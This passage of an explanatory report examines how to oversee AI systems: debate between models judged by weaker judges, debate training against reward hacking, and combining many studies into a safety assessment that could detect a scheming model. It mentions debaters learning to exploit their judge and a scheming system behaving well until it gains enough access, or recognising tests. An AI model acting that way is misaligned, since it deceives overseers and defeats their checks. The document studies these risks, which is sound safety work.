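Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain some of this variation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second criticise it and a weaker third judge the solution. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer debate. They could check all the answers by computer,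 and they do not claim that the result extends to fuzzy tasks. They also cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which oversight succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger.

Developers can also use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues describe the experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI system's feedback. In another experiment they cite, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it.

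Bowkis and colleagues raise two further problems for using these methods in a safety assessment. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Decomposition would still help if people judged these questions better than the original one, but nobody knows how often they would. Second, the answers will be correlated probabilities, and existing methods do not combine these satisfactorily. Even if ten debates each correctly established what one study found, the overseer might still multiply the results as if they were independent.

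*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a claim only if it passes several checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If the checks share a weakness, together they may protect the overseer little better than a single check would.

### What simulation methods can contribute

The methods that scientists use to justify relying on simulations help with four of the five premises, to different degrees:

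| Difficulty | Methods that help | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can only study proxies | Tests on models with known hidden goals | Whether the proxy still works for a more capable system |
| The judgements are fuzzy | Several separate analyses of the same evidence | Biases that all the analysts share |
| Errors survive review | Planted errors and comparison of results | Errors that nobody thinks of planting |
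| Studies share assumptions | Sensitivity analysis and studies with different assumptions | Assumptions that nobody has identified |
| No safe trial can correct the assessment | None | Whether the assessment is right |

Researchers can run a known-answer test by training a model to scheme and running the ten studies on it. If the model passes all ten, the overseer learns that the studies can all fail together. A commenter who tests AI systems in the physical world, such as vehicles, adds that engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover. The commenter accepts that this does not show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment at all, or help with combining correlated studies.

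An overseer can examine the fuzzy judgements by giving several teams the same evidence and comparing their risk estimates. A wide spread would show that the assessment depends heavily on who wrote it, but a narrow one could reflect a shared bias. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest to find out which errors reviewers miss. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with the help of agents.

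Sensitivity analysis is most useful for the aggregation problem. In the example with ten studies, the chance of scheming is 0.3 percent if the shared assumption has a 1 percent chance of being false, and 7 percent if it has a 30 percent chance. The overseer therefore learns more by investigating the assumption than by ordering another ninety studies. Using different kinds of evidence also lowers the risk. If five studies rely on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption separately has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance of scheming falls from 2.5 percent to 0.4 percent.

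None of these methods provides the missing decisive test. The US nuclear weapons laboratories cannot run their decisive test either, but they have records of nearly 1,200 earlier explosions. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. A model that researchers trained to scheme is only a substitute, because it may be easier to catch than a system that acquired its own goal and can recognise a test.

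Developers can release a system in stages and limit what it can do, so less depends on the safety assessment. But a scheming system would have a reason to behave well until it had enough access to do serious harm. Redwood Research also expects such controls to become infeasible once systems are capable enough.
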